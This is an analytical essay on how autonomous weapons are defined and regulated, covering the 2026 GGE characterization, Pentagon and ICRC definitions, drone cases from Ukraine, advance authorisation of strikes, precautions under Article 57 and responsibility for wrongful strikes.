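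Horowitz and Scharre had taken the opposite view of such systems. They counted at least 30 countries with defences that can fire without a human pressing a button for each target, and noted that these had raised no significant legal questions for decades. They consider these systems to be under meaningful control because people decide the rules, switch the system on, watch it and can turn it off. But the lack of controversy may only mean that few outsiders looked closely. In a footnote, Horowitz and Scharre themselves cite the Patriot shootings as a real example of a weapon striking the wrong targets in a way that might leave no human responsible.

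The claim that human control has declined is also open to question. Gunners who aimed by eye shot down friendly aircraft too, so people may not have had more control in the past. Notorious failures are a poor measure of a trend, and their causes differ. The crew of the Vincennes misread accurate data from their own ship, so that case is weak evidence that automation reduced human control.

A better defence of existing practice, that an incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond, justifies quick decisions in air defence but not in most drone strikes. An army attacking a truck with a drone can often delay the strike or let the truck go, so it cannot justify a 14-second check by citing a crew that believed a missile was about to hit them.

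## When AI-assisted targeting becomes an autonomous weapon

Lesia's drones attack only what she confirms, so under the usual definitions they are not autonomous weapons, even though she confirms nearly everything. If her headquarters changed one setting so that the drones attacked unless she objected in time, they would become autonomous weapons. The distinction matters because the Pentagon puts many autonomous weapons through an extra approval process, and the human-control requirements that states have worked out in Geneva apply only to weapons that fit the definition there.

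Classifying a weapon as autonomous does not make it illegal, and some autonomous weapons are decades old. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships. It entered service in 1980, and it searches for missiles, tracks them and fires without operator input during the engagement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that many governments in the Geneva talks wanted a broad definition of autonomous weapons because covering a weapon would not mean banning it.

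### The definitions word by word

The most important texts on this question are the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and paragraph 25 of the report that the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted in September 2026.

| Category | What the weapon does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Directive: autonomous | "Can select and engage targets" once activated | No further intervention by an operator |
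| Directive: operator-supervised | The same | An operator can step in and stop an engagement |
| Directive: semi-autonomous | "Is intended to only engage" targets that someone chose | An operator selects individual targets or specific target groups |
| ICRC | Selects and engages one or more targets | No human intervention |
| Paragraph 25 | Is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target | No intervention by a human operating the system |

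To engage a target is to attack it. The smaller words cause most of the trouble.

The Directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do, but semi-autonomous weapons by how their users intend to use them. Read literally, both definitions fit a drone that can search a road for trucks by itself but that its army intends to use only against vehicles a pilot has marked. An army that wanted to avoid the extra approval process would have reason to stress its intentions.

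An operator-supervised weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon. The operator can interrupt an attack, but it goes ahead if the operator does nothing. A Patriot battery that fires unless its crew vetoes the launch is an example. A maker that advertises a human "on the loop" is therefore describing an autonomous weapon.

The semi-autonomous category is broad. It includes software that finds and tracks possible targets, points them out to an operator and guides the weapon to them, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack. Most of the onboard AI that analysts have confirmed in Ukraine would fall into this category.

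The ICRC's wording, which Sari quotes, describes what a weapon does, not what it could do. On a literal reading, a drone whose search function stayed off for a whole flight would not have been an autonomous weapon on that flight, but under paragraph 25 it would have been.

### How paragraph 25 took shape

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the chair's presentation in the transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Paragraph 25 of the report offers a "characterization" of lethal autonomous weapons systems, which commits governments to less than a "definition" would and creates no obligations. At a conference in November, states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*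 (2026).

Even so, groups that want much stricter rules think well of the paragraph. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the July draft's version "workable and principled". In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch listed the characterization among the final report's positive elements but accused Russia, the United States and others of weakening the text.

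In November 2024 the CCW Group of Governmental Experts provisionally agreed on wording that covered systems that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target (Congressional Research Service, 2025). With "and/or", the wording would have covered an armed drone that identified a truck by itself, even if a pilot then chose whether to attack it. Negotiators dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) refers to a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening "in the execution of these tasks". Joining the verbs with "and" narrows the class of weapons. It also lets a maker argue that a weapon falls outside the class if a person helps with any one of the three tasks.

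States also disagreed about the word "lethal". South Korea wanted the main sentence to mention lethal force or causing death. Ireland objected that this would upset a compromise in subparagraph (b), under which a weapon can still fit the characterization even if a particular use kills nobody. Panama added that "lethal" has no legal basis in IHL, which protects civilian objects and forbids injuring civilians as well as killing them. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the September session, records these exchanges. The compromise in subparagraph (b) is important for drones because many of them attack parked vehicles with nobody inside.

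Shortly before the report's adoption, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, read out the understandings the group had worked from. An unofficial, machine-made United Nations transcript records him as telling delegates that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them in the main sentence, and that a system's primary function and design purpose are irrelevant. The group had considered proposals based on those tests and had not adopted them. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said. The speech-recognition software may have got single words wrong, but he made the point in several ways, so the meaning is hardly in doubt.

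His reading closes the gap in the Directive, because a drone that can find and attack targets by itself stays under paragraph 25 even if its maker declares that it is meant only for marked targets.

### A chosen group or a class of targets

Someone always tells an autonomous weapon what to look for, so if that counted as choosing the target, no weapon would be autonomous. Subparagraph (a) therefore still covers a weapon when people have defined a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not when they have determined the specific target or a "specific group of targets".

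The phrase "specific group of targets" worried many delegations. Bangladesh argued that it might let a system pick out individual targets within a broader category, and preferred "a group of specific targets", which would make clear that a human had determined each one. The ICRC, Panama and Colombia wanted the same change. South Korea thought that moving the word would make the text redundant. Spain saw no need for "specific" before "group", but could accept it there. The chair kept his word order but recorded that the phrase means a grouping that the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category or class within which the system determines what to attack does not count as such a group, and does not take the weapon out of paragraph 25.

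A commander who watches six army trucks leave a depot and sends a drone to hit any one of them has chosen a specific group, although the drone picks the truck. If the order were instead to hit any army truck on the road that afternoon, the commander would have chosen only a class. The drone might strike the same truck under either order, but only the first order limits it to vehicles someone has looked at.

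Suppose a bread van joins the six trucks while the drone is on its way. The commander never chose the van, so a drone that attacks it has gone outside the group. A detector that tracks the six individual trucks might leave the van alone. One that looks for "vehicles in column" would not, because it detects a class of vehicles, although the order was for a particular group.

Ireland called the exclusion a loophole because the operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack, and Germany, New Zealand and Nigeria were open to this or supported it. The chair's recorded explanation contains no time limit, so a commander could claim to have chosen a group two hours before the strike, even if half of it had since driven away.

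Large groups cause a similar problem. If "the vehicles of that brigade" are scattered over thirty kilometres of front, nobody has seen them all, even though the description sounds specific. A practical test would be whether the commander could tell, without consulting the software, if any given vehicle belonged to the group. The commander could do this for the six trucks, but for the brigade the answer would depend on how the detector had been trained.

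### What it means to select a target

Nearly every definition of an autonomous weapon depends on the word "select", and negotiators spent two years on the verbs around it without agreeing on what selecting a target involves. Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, tries to answer that question by looking at how armies choose targets.

In everyday language, selecting means choosing among alternatives by some criterion. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, this happens in many stages, and the pool of candidates shrinks at each one. Political leaders decide which sets of targets planners may consider. Analysts find and describe candidates, others check the intelligence, and reviewers establish whether each candidate is a lawful military objective. Commanders rank those that pass. Just before the attack, the crew must confirm that the object in front of them is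 the approved target.

A weapon that carries out the last stages alone has therefore not done all the selecting. Suppose an area contains 400 objects, 12 of which are trucks. An operator who orders a drone to attack a truck narrows the candidates to 12, and the software selects one of them. If a pilot instead marks a particular truck on the screen, the software only follows it. The human rules out most of the objects in both cases, but chooses the particular truck only in the second.

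Sari concludes that lawyers should worry less about verbs and more about how people and software divide this work. He breaks the attacker's legal duty to verify a target into four tasks:

- gathering information about the object;
- assessing how reliable that information is;
- deciding whether the object is a lawful target;
- confirming that this particular object is the one the attack will hit, which he calls individuation.

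People can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but not whether a particular object that a sensor detects later is a rocket launcher or an ice-cream van. If software selects the object after launch, the software has to identify it.

Two weapons in service show how much the division of work between people and machine can vary. *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Sari's shorter version of the argument, describes the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area, compares the radar emissions it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. It breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Before launch, people decide that such radars are lawful targets, assemble the library and set how close a match must be. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, has a mode in which it learns what types of target look like and matches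 them to what its camera sees. People do the same preparatory work, but more depends on the machine because it has to infer from an object's appearance that it is military, rather than detect a hostile radar's transmissions. A drone that searches for trucks is closer to the SPICE-250.

Sari wanted the GGE to delete "identify" and return to "select and engage", with selection understood to include identification. He argues that if people have already picked the particular object, software that recognises it on arrival is only pursuing a chosen target, and that otherwise the software is selecting the target. The chair's reading of paragraph 25 keeps all three verbs but puts the boundary in almost the same place, where someone determines the specific target.

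That boundary is useful because one can apply it to a single strike by asking who chose that particular object as the target. The answer is less clear if the drone loses sight of the target on the way.

### Five cases from the war in Ukraine

The verdicts below assume that each system works as reported.

| Case | Who picks the object | Directive | Paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock on a vehicle that the pilot marked | Pilot | Semi-autonomous | Not covered |
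| Operator approves one of several boxes | Operator, from what the software shows | Semi-autonomous | Not covered, unless the drone can also attack without approval |
| Drone given an area and a vehicle class | Software | Autonomous | Covered |
| Russia's V2U | Software, if accounts of it are right | Autonomous | Covered |
| Ten drones near Chasiv Yar | Software, according to the developer | Autonomous | Covered |

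When a pilot puts a marker on a truck and software steers the drone into it, the pilot has selected the target. A basic tracker that follows a patch of contrast cannot select another truck, though it may malfunction and slip onto a bush.

A lock that uses a trained model is harder to classify. Suppose the truck drives behind some trees, the tracker loses it, and the model finds a truck on the far side. If that is a different truck, the software has selected a target that no human chose, even though it worked as designed. A designer could limit this by requiring the drone to break off unless the vehicle reappears within a second or two, roughly where its path would have taken it. Without such a limit, the lock becomes a short search for any vehicle of the same class, and there seems to be little reason for paragraph 25 to exclude it.

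The evidence for ordinary target lock is the strongest of the five, since soldiers, makers and independent analysts all describe it.

Reports about Ukraine's Azov corps describe software that draws boxes around possible targets and an operator who approves one for attack. In Sari's terms, the software is a decision-support system, even though it is on the same aircraft as the warhead, because at least one human decision comes between its output and the explosion.

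An operator who chooses among several targets is selecting in the ordinary sense, but only from those the software presents. If eleven vehicles are in view and the software boxes three, it has already excluded eight. An operator who gets one box at a time has nothing to compare and can only accept or refuse each one.

An account like this establishes how the unit is supposed to work. Finding out whether operators exercise much judgement requires records of how often they refuse and how long they spend on each box, and no such public figures exist for Ukrainian drones.

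An operator sends a drone to a stretch of road with instructions to attack any truck it finds there, and then loses contact with it. The drone is an autonomous weapon under all the definitions. Under the chair's reading, paragraph 25 still covers it because the instruction to look for trucks only specifies the target's characteristics.

The ICRC's working paper shows why the choice of target class matters. A civilian bus may become a military objective while carrying soldiers in the morning, then go back to carrying civilians by the afternoon. A drone that recognizes buses only by their appearance cannot detect that change. A tank raises fewer such problems because it is military by nature.

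The main evidence that Ukraine uses drones in this way is its defence ministry's statement that such systems act according to the "mission logic". That phrase could describe a drone that attacks at once or one that sends a picture and waits for approval. The ministry also insists that a person makes the final choice. Both statements can be true if the ministry regards sending the drone to the area as the final choice, but it would not count as one under paragraph 25.

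**The V2U**, a Russian strike drone, reportedly has no link to an operator. If so, nobody can approve its attack or call it off once it is airborne. But it is an autonomous weapon only if it also picks its own target. A drone without a link might be flying to coordinates that a planner chose from a satellite picture, as cruise missiles have done for decades.

Ukraine's military intelligence says that the V2U chooses its own targets. A Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist gave a similar account in May 2025, describing Russian drones that chose targets without anyone's authorisation. Both sources are on Ukraine's side of the war, but they have a practical reason to be accurate, because Ukrainian troops need to know whether jamming will stop these drones. Wreckage can show that a drone has no radio and carries a camera and a capable computer. It is harder to tell from wreckage what rule the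 software followed when it attacked, or whether a planner had loaded a picture of a particular target beforehand. The V2U is probably an autonomous weapon, but its lack of a radio link is the weaker part of the evidence for that.

In June 2026, New Scientist reported a battlefield test near Chasiv Yar, a town in eastern Ukraine, in which ten drones are said to have searched for and attacked targets with no human involved after launch. If the account is accurate, the drones were autonomous weapons under every definition in the table.

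The claim rests on one developer's statement and a later observation of the site, without video from the drones. Inspecting the site can confirm that drones hit something there, but not whether a person or the software chose the target, because a drone steered by hand leaves the same wreckage. The drones' logs could show who chose it if they recorded every command received between launch and impact. Video would show what else the drones had in view and passed over. The developer also has an interest in being first. The account may still be true, and a company that can already build a target lock with a trained model could readily build the technology it describes.

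A test this small would also prove little about reliability, even if all ten drones had attacked lawful targets. With a true error rate of one in four, that result would still occur about 6 per cent of the time (0.75^10).

### A drone that changes mode when the link fails

Many drones can work in more than one way, although the five cases treat each as having only one. For example, a drone might draw boxes around possible targets on its pilot's screen and wait for approval as long as the link holds. If jamming cuts the link, its software might break off the attack or continue towards a vehicle the pilot has already approved. In either case, a human has picked every target it can hit. If the software instead starts looking for another vehicle, it selects the target itself while nobody can watch.

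Under the chair's reading, a drone with that last function is an autonomous weapon from takeoff, even if the link never fails during the flight. The word "can" in the Directive supports the same conclusion, although a maker might cite the drone's intended use to argue otherwise. A natural reading of the ICRC's wording is that the drone becomes an autonomous weapon when it starts to search.

Classifying a weapon by its capability makes more sense for anyone who has to review it in advance, because reviewers can't know which flights the enemy will jam. If the label depended on what happened in the air, a Ukrainian drone would be an autonomous weapon only when a Russian jammer was switched on. Reviewers also need to test the search function most of all, since no human will be there to correct it.

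The drawback is that the label then covers many drones whose pilots choose every target in practice. A unit might fly a hundred missions without using the search function and still be operating autonomous weapons. This matters little if the rules for such weapons are easy to meet when a pilot is in control, but it could be a burden if the rules require a separate approval for each type of weapon.

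It is also hard to reconcile with the exclusion for targets that people have determined. If the pilot marks one truck and the link holds, a human has selected the target even though the drone is capable of selecting one itself. The exclusion could be read as covering any attack on a chosen target, so that the same drone moves in and out of paragraph 25 from one flight to the next, or as covering only weapons that can only pursue a chosen target. The chair's insistence on capability favours the narrower exclusion. States that want to could still keep their fire-and-forget missiles out of the discussion, as long as those missiles cannot select a different target.

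The word "capable" needs its own limits. It surely covers a function that the crew can enable from a menu, but not one that would take a new model and six months of engineering. Drones that a software update could convert into autonomous weapons overnight fall in between. An army that applied the chair's reading fully would have to reclassify a drone after every update that affects how it finds or follows targets, and an outside inspector could not do so by looking at the hardware.

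### A human who approves without judging

Classification by capability counts some drones under close human control as autonomous weapons, but the requirement that no human intervene leaves out systems in which a human takes part without exercising any control. Lesia confirms a box every ten seconds, and each confirmation is an intervention. Under the wording of all three texts, her drones are therefore not autonomous weapons, provided they cannot attack without her.

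Suppose she receives 100 boxes in a shift, 20 of them wrong, and rejects only two, both of them wrong. Her drones carry out 98 attacks, 18 of them on the wrong object. If the drones had attacked automatically, they would have carried out 100 attacks, 20 of them on the wrong object. The difference is slight for anyone living near the road, although the two arrangements would fall into different legal categories.

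Sari's broad reading of "select", which includes identifying a target, addresses part of this problem. A maker might add a button for a person to confirm that the drone is looking at a truck, but let the software choose which truck. If identifying and selecting were separate tasks, the maker could argue that a human took part in one of them. Under the broad reading, that argument fails because the software still chose the truck. But the broad reading doesn't cover Lesia, who nominally approves the particular target.

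It seems better to keep a formal definition of human intervention and to demand real judgement through the separate standard of meaningful human control. Counting only a considered decision as intervention would describe Lesia's situation more accurately, but it would make the category almost impossible to use. The same drone would become an autonomous weapon when its operator tired near the end of a twelve-hour shift, or when a less attentive operator took over. A lawyer reviewing it before purchase would have to predict how attentive its future operators would be. However, under a formal definition, rules written only for autonomous weapons will not apply to Lesia, and a headquarters could avoid them by adding a button for the operator to press.

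Even if Lesia presses the button without thinking, drones that need her approval stop attacking when she leaves her desk or the link drops, whereas drones that attack unless she objects will hit whatever is in all 100 boxes, including the 20 wrong ones.

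## Approving a strike before the connection is lost

An attack that needs Lesia's approval stops when her link drops. A commander who expects jamming and wants the attack to continue can approve it in advance. Under this prior authorisation, a person sets limits while the link still works, and the drone acts within them after the link is lost. Even a careful commander has to give this approval before anyone can see what the scene will look like when the drone attacks.

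### What goes into the order

Suppose an invented commander, Oksana, wants to destroy howitzers that are firing from farmland behind the front. Her order has five parts.

| Part of the order | What Oksana decides |
|---|---|
| Target profile | Howitzers |
| Area | One square kilometre of fields, crossed by a farm road |
| Duration | Until 20 minutes after the last reconnaissance picture |
| Number of attacks | One |
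| Loss of link | Keep searching until the time runs out, then disarm |

The target profile is hard to set because it can match things other than the intended target. In a 2019 discussion paper, Article 36 defines it as the set of conditions under which a weapon applies force. Oksana's order is for a howitzer, but the drone attacks anything its detector scores highly enough as one. The paper compares this with an anti-personnel mine, which armies lay for enemy soldiers but which may explode under any weight above ten kilograms, including a child or a cow. Oksana therefore needs to know what else in that square kilometre could match. If the makers tested the detector only on military vehicles, she can't tell from their results how it handles a combine harvester.

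The more attacks an order approves, the more likely it is that at least one will hit the wrong object. If each attack has an independent 5 per cent chance of this mistake, an order for ten attacks has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.95^10).

Oksana could have set the drone to break off when the link fails, or to finish only an attack she had already approved. Because she lets it search for a new target instead, the other four limits have to substitute for human review.

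*Meaningful human command* (2023) recommends writing such orders as "advance control directives" and compares them to the advance care directives that patients write in case they can no longer speak for themselves. An order to a machine has to spell out many more options and risks than an order to a soldier, because soldiers can interpret their orders. A patient's directive rarely fits the situation exactly, so doctors and relatives interpret it. Oksana's directive may not fit exactly either, and nobody on the drone can interpret it.

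### What she can judge beforehand

Oksana can settle many questions before launch. She knows that howitzers are military objectives and what these ones are doing to her troops. Analysts can find out whether anyone still lives on the farm, and specialists can estimate how far the warhead's fragments will fly.

She cannot know whether the object that the detector finds in the fourteenth minute will be a howitzer, whether a farmer will have stopped beside it, or whether its crew will be surrendering. The troops under fire may also have withdrawn by then. In that case, destroying the howitzer may achieve much less, and civilian harm that would have been proportionate at launch may be excessive.

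The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes from this uncertainty that commanders who activate an autonomous weapon must make sure that every strike it could carry out would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. They must also allow for changes that they can reasonably foresee. Oksana could attempt this for one square kilometre and 20 minutes, for example by considering a howitzer standing alone, a howitzer beside the farmhouse and a harvester that the detector mistakes for a howitzer. Nobody could do the same for 30 kilometres of road over six hours, so she could not make the required judgement without tight limits on area and time.

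If she allowed three strikes, she would also have to decide whether to assess their proportionality together. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It accepts that the expected advantage can come from a larger operation, as when several weapons destroy the radars of one air-defence system. Without such a connection, each strike has to be proportionate by itself.

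According to SIPRI (2023), the United States asks for less, arguing that a commander may use an autonomous function to attack specific targets that the commander did not know of when activating the weapon. It accepts some uncertainty about when and where the weapon will strike, as long as the weapon attacks only targets that match its programmed profile, within a set area. Legal experts at a SIPRI workshop disagreed about whether the law requires the user to foresee only what the weapon will attack, or also when and where. Every attack must be aimed at a "specific military objective", and the experts also disagreed about whether this can be a whole class of objects, such as tanks.

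### How quickly a judgement ages

Suppose the last reconnaissance picture shows no civilians in the area, and that civilians enter it at random, on average once every 30 minutes. The chance that no one enters within *t* minutes is e^(−t/30), so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − e^(−t/30). The table compares this area with a quieter one, where someone enters on average once every ten hours.

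| Time since the last picture | Entry every 30 minutes | Entry every 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 15% | 1% |
| 10 minutes | 28% | 2% |
| 20 minutes | 49% | 3% |
| 1 hour | 86% | 10% |
| 2 hours | 98% | 18% |

To keep the chance of an entry below 5 per cent, Oksana would have to limit her approval to about a minute and a half in the busier area and half an hour in the quieter one.

The time runs from the last look at the area, not from take-off. If the picture is 20 minutes old at take-off and the flight takes 40 minutes, the information is an hour old when the drone arrives. Enlarging the area has a similar effect to waiting. If the order covers a second road as busy as the first, entries come twice as often, and the chance of at least one entry within ten minutes rises from 28 to 49 per cent.

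People who enter an area may leave before the strike, so an entry does not necessarily put anyone in danger. If everyone who enters the busier area drives through in five minutes, the chance that someone is there at a given moment levels off at about 15 per cent, however old the picture gets. The chance keeps rising only if people stay, for example when a family comes back to feed its animals.

Which figure matters more depends on the target profile. A drone that reliably attacks only howitzers endangers people who are close to one when it strikes, so even the 15 per cent figure overstates the risk to passing traffic. If the drone is looking for trucks, a civilian truck can trigger the attack. Every truck that enters the area is another chance for a mistake, and an hour-long search gives many such chances.

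Real traffic isn't random, since buses keep to timetables and farmers go out in the morning. A commander with local knowledge can therefore predict it better than the formula, but one who hasn't heard that a nearby village is being evacuated will do much worse.

Article 36 cites a 2019 ICRC statement that legal assessments must be "reasonably proximate in time" to the strike and that planning assumptions must stay valid until then. Neither organisation sets a limit in minutes. A single limit would be hard to justify, since 20 minutes is far too long in one of these areas but may be acceptable in the other.

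### The duty to cancel an attack that nobody can see

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A pilot who sees a bus pull up on live video has to turn the drone away if that is still possible.

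Suppose instead that the bus arrives after Oksana's link has failed. If nobody sees it, nothing has become apparent to anyone, so on a literal reading the duty never arises. An attacker could then avoid the duty by not observing the target. If a reconnaissance crew sees the bus and tells Oksana, the duty clearly arises, but she can no longer reach the drone.

The ICRC responds by looking at what Oksana did earlier. It argues that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions by themselves, because the duty to cancel continues during the attack. It says designers should let users monitor an autonomous weapon, intervene and switch it off in time. A weapon that does not allow this needs an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. A commander also cannot use the weapon's limitations to excuse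 a missing precaution. If Oksana could feasibly have used a fibre-optic drone, which would have let her call off the strike, the law may have required her to use it.

Oksana expected the jamming and wrote her order because of it, so she has to justify choosing a weapon she knew she would be unable to stop. She could reply that nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and that the law does not demand the impossible. That is a good defence of her conduct after the link failed, but a weaker defence of her order.

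Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a person to make these judgements, and that autonomous weapons may one day perform the analysis as well as people or better. On this view, software that detected the bus and broke off the attack could satisfy the duty to cancel. The ICRC replies that some of the precautions are addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. The wording does not settle the matter, because that phrase introduces the duties to verify targets and choose weapons carefully, while the clause on cancelling an attack does not specify who must do so.

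Article 36 objects on practical grounds to relying on software for this. The law presumes that people and ordinary civilian objects are civilian in case of doubt, but software can spare only what its makers have taught it to recognise. This puts the burden on civilians to look like civilians. Many ambulances are ordinary vans whose markings may be hard to see. Commanders may also approve attacks in more doubtful places because they trust the safeguard. Article 36 suggests that users should not count on the function when judging whether an attack is lawful. This seems sensible for drones at present. An army could fit the function and still approve only strikes that would be lawful even if it failed.

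### Shells, missiles, mines and radar hunters

Some defenders of onboard AI say that it changes nothing important, because armies have long used weapons that nobody can call back. Whether they are right depends on what the human knows when releasing the weapon and what the machine determines afterwards.

| Weapon | What the human knows at release | What the machine determines later |
|---|---|---|
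| Artillery shell | The place, and the time to within a minute or two | At most, when to explode |
| Cruise missile aimed at a building | The building and the approximate time | How to stay on course |
| Mine | Where it lies, if it stays put | Who or what sets it off, and when |
| Loitering anti-radar weapon | The area and the types of radar | Which radar to attack, and when |
| Drone sent to find trucks | The area and the class of vehicle | Which object to attack, and when |

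In Article 36's terms, people aim the shell and the cruise missile at a "where and when", and the other three weapons at a "what".

The comparison with a shell works for a drone that loses its link while following a howitzer that a pilot has marked, because a person has looked at that object and chosen it, and little time is left before the strike. The cruise missile may fly for an hour or more, long enough for people to enter the target building, but the building will still be there, and planners may have studied for weeks who uses it. Neither comparison fits a drone that has been given only an area to search and a class of vehicle to attack, because nobody has examined the object it will hit.

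Such a drone has more in common with a mine, which weakens the case for fewer rules. A 1907 Hague convention required unanchored contact mines at sea to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. A similar rule for drones would limit how long they may search after the link fails. The rules for landmines became stricter over time. A 1996 protocol required armies to fence and monitor some minefields and to limit how long certain mines stay active, and in 1997 most states banned anti-personnel mines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans most of those weapons but exempts some that release fewer than ten explosive submunitions, if each submunition seeks a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself. These treaties contain nearly every kind of limit in Oksana's order.

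The anti-radar weapon is the best precedent for the defenders. The Harpy NG, a newer model of the Israeli weapon, can stay in the air for up to nine hours, according to a source that Jensen quotes. If civilians entered its area once every half hour on average, at least one would almost certainly do so in that time. The weapon can distinguish military from civilian objects fairly well, because a bus does not transmit like an air-defence radar. But it cannot detect people standing next to the radar, so even here people have to judge proportionality from what they know about the area. A drone that hunts trucks also cannot detect bystanders, and trucks are much less distinctive targets than radars.

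The comparison can favor the drone. Oksana's drone stops searching after 20 minutes and can attack only once, whereas a mine may lie in a field for years. If the drone works as intended, it may endanger fewer civilians than some weapons that armies still use lawfully. The argument from older weapons therefore supports some narrow uses of onboard AI, but not every drone that keeps searching after the link fails.

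### Limiting the targets

In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC proposed new treaty rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people, or that people set off by their presence, proximity or contact. The rules would limit all other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. Earlier drafts of the Geneva text had contained this limit.

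The argument for the second rule is that information ages, so a commander who approves a strike in advance needs targets whose legal status will probably be the same when the weapon arrives. A howitzer meets that condition, but a truck borrowed by soldiers may be back in civilian use by then. The ICRC adds that fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape. Most experts at SIPRI's workshop seem to have agreed that autonomous weapons would more reliably identify objects that are military by nature.

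The rule alone would not make Oksana's strike safe, because a farmer can still stop beside a howitzer. Even a tank's status can change, since destroying one that has already burnt out usually brings no military advantage. The ICRC therefore combines the rule with limits on area, duration and scale, and wants autonomous weapons used only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

People's status can change within seconds and may depend on their intentions. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. If he does it to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and loses his protection from attack while he does so, but he keeps it if he only means to sell them. A camera would record the same movements either way. Surrender can be just as ambiguous, because a soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder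 it. Some governments treat a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. The ICRC also warns that swarms of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or wounds could leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on that basis.

Better recognition might weaken this case. SIPRI notes that a number of states and experts attribute the concerns to current technology, which may one day match or surpass human recognition. But better software would not answer Article 36's moral objection that a machine should not kill people by reducing them to patterns of sensor data, even if every pattern belongs to a lawful target. The objection protects soldiers as well as civilians, but it applies only to weapons whose target profiles represent people. It does not cover a drone that is set to detect and attack tanks, even though the attack may kill the crew.

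Some governments and lawyers reply that existing law is sufficient. The United Kingdom told the Geneva group in 2019, in a statement quoted by Jensen, that nobody had clearly shown with evidence why existing regulation was inadequate. It added that weapons which could not meet the legal standards would remain unlawful to use. On this view, sending a drone to hunt trucks on a road full of refugees is already illegal, and a further treaty would add little. Jensen goes further and finds no requirement in current law for human judgement in selecting and attacking targets. Because states hold widely different views on the question, he thinks nobody can claim that a prohibition already exists.

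That disagreement also weakens the claim that existing law is enough. If lawyers cannot agree whether a class of trucks counts as a specific military objective, a commander who wants to obey the law does not know what to put in the order. The ICRC likewise argues that new rules would bring clarity, although it also wants them to go beyond current law.

A more serious objection is that limits based on the type of target are crude. Suppose an army sends a drone to attack any truck inside an enemy ammunition depot during the next five minutes, and reliable surveillance shows that no civilians can get in. The ICRC's rule would forbid this attack because a truck is a military target only when it is used for military purposes, even though the risk to civilians would be very small. A rule based on the circumstances of each attack would allow it, but commanders would also have to decide, under pressure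 and with ageing images, whether a particular road was as free of civilians as that depot.

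## Who is responsible for a wrong strike

A commander can wrongly judge that a road is free of civilians, software can mislabel a vehicle, and the person checking the label can miss the error. If these mistakes together lead to a wrong strike, each person may have acted understandably, and it becomes hard to say who should answer for the deaths.

### The van on the road

In an invented case, a strike drone is flying along a road behind the front when its onboard model labels a white van an army truck, with a score of 0.91. The operator, Petro, looks at the picture for six seconds and approves the attack. Three seconds later jamming cuts the link, and the drone, now tracking the van by itself, hits it. The van belongs to an electricity company, and the strike kills two repairmen.

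Petro could see a blurred shape with a high roof. He might have noticed the ladder on it if he had looked longer, and he could have refused. He didn't know how often the model mistakes vans for trucks, because nobody had told him. After the link dropped, he couldn't change anything.

His commander, Halyna, had allowed strikes on trucks along this road. She had hours to ask the local authorities who was working there and to find out what else the model misidentifies as a truck. She could have limited the order to tanks and howitzers, or required a check with a second drone before any strike.

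The developer's engineers had found in testing that the model labels about one high-roofed van in twelve as an army truck. They could have retrained the model or changed the label on the screen to "truck or van". Instead, they described the problem in an annex to the test report they sent to the defence ministry. Officials there approved the model and did not pass the warning to any unit.

Lena Trabucco, who wrote a three-part series on human control in the journal International Law Studies, divides the work in a similar way. In her summary for Just Security, *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, developers choose the training data and decide what the screen shows. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, where and against what. Operators guide, watch and stop it. People often treat operators like Petro, who had control for nine seconds, as the last safeguard, but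 Trabucco thinks that in some ways operators have the least control of the three.

She also argues that commanders must understand a weapon's risks but don't need to write code, just as they don't need to know the physics of a bullet. Halyna therefore can't excuse herself by saying she isn't an engineer. She has a better excuse if she asked about the model's errors and the ministry told her nothing.

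### Four kinds of responsibility

| Kind | Who bears it | What someone must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | Anyone who contributed | That the person acted wrongly and could have known better |
| Individual criminal liability | A person who commits, orders or assists a war crime | Usually intent or knowledge |
| Command responsibility | A commander | That the commander knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them |
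| State responsibility | The state | That conduct attributable to the state broke a rule that binds it |

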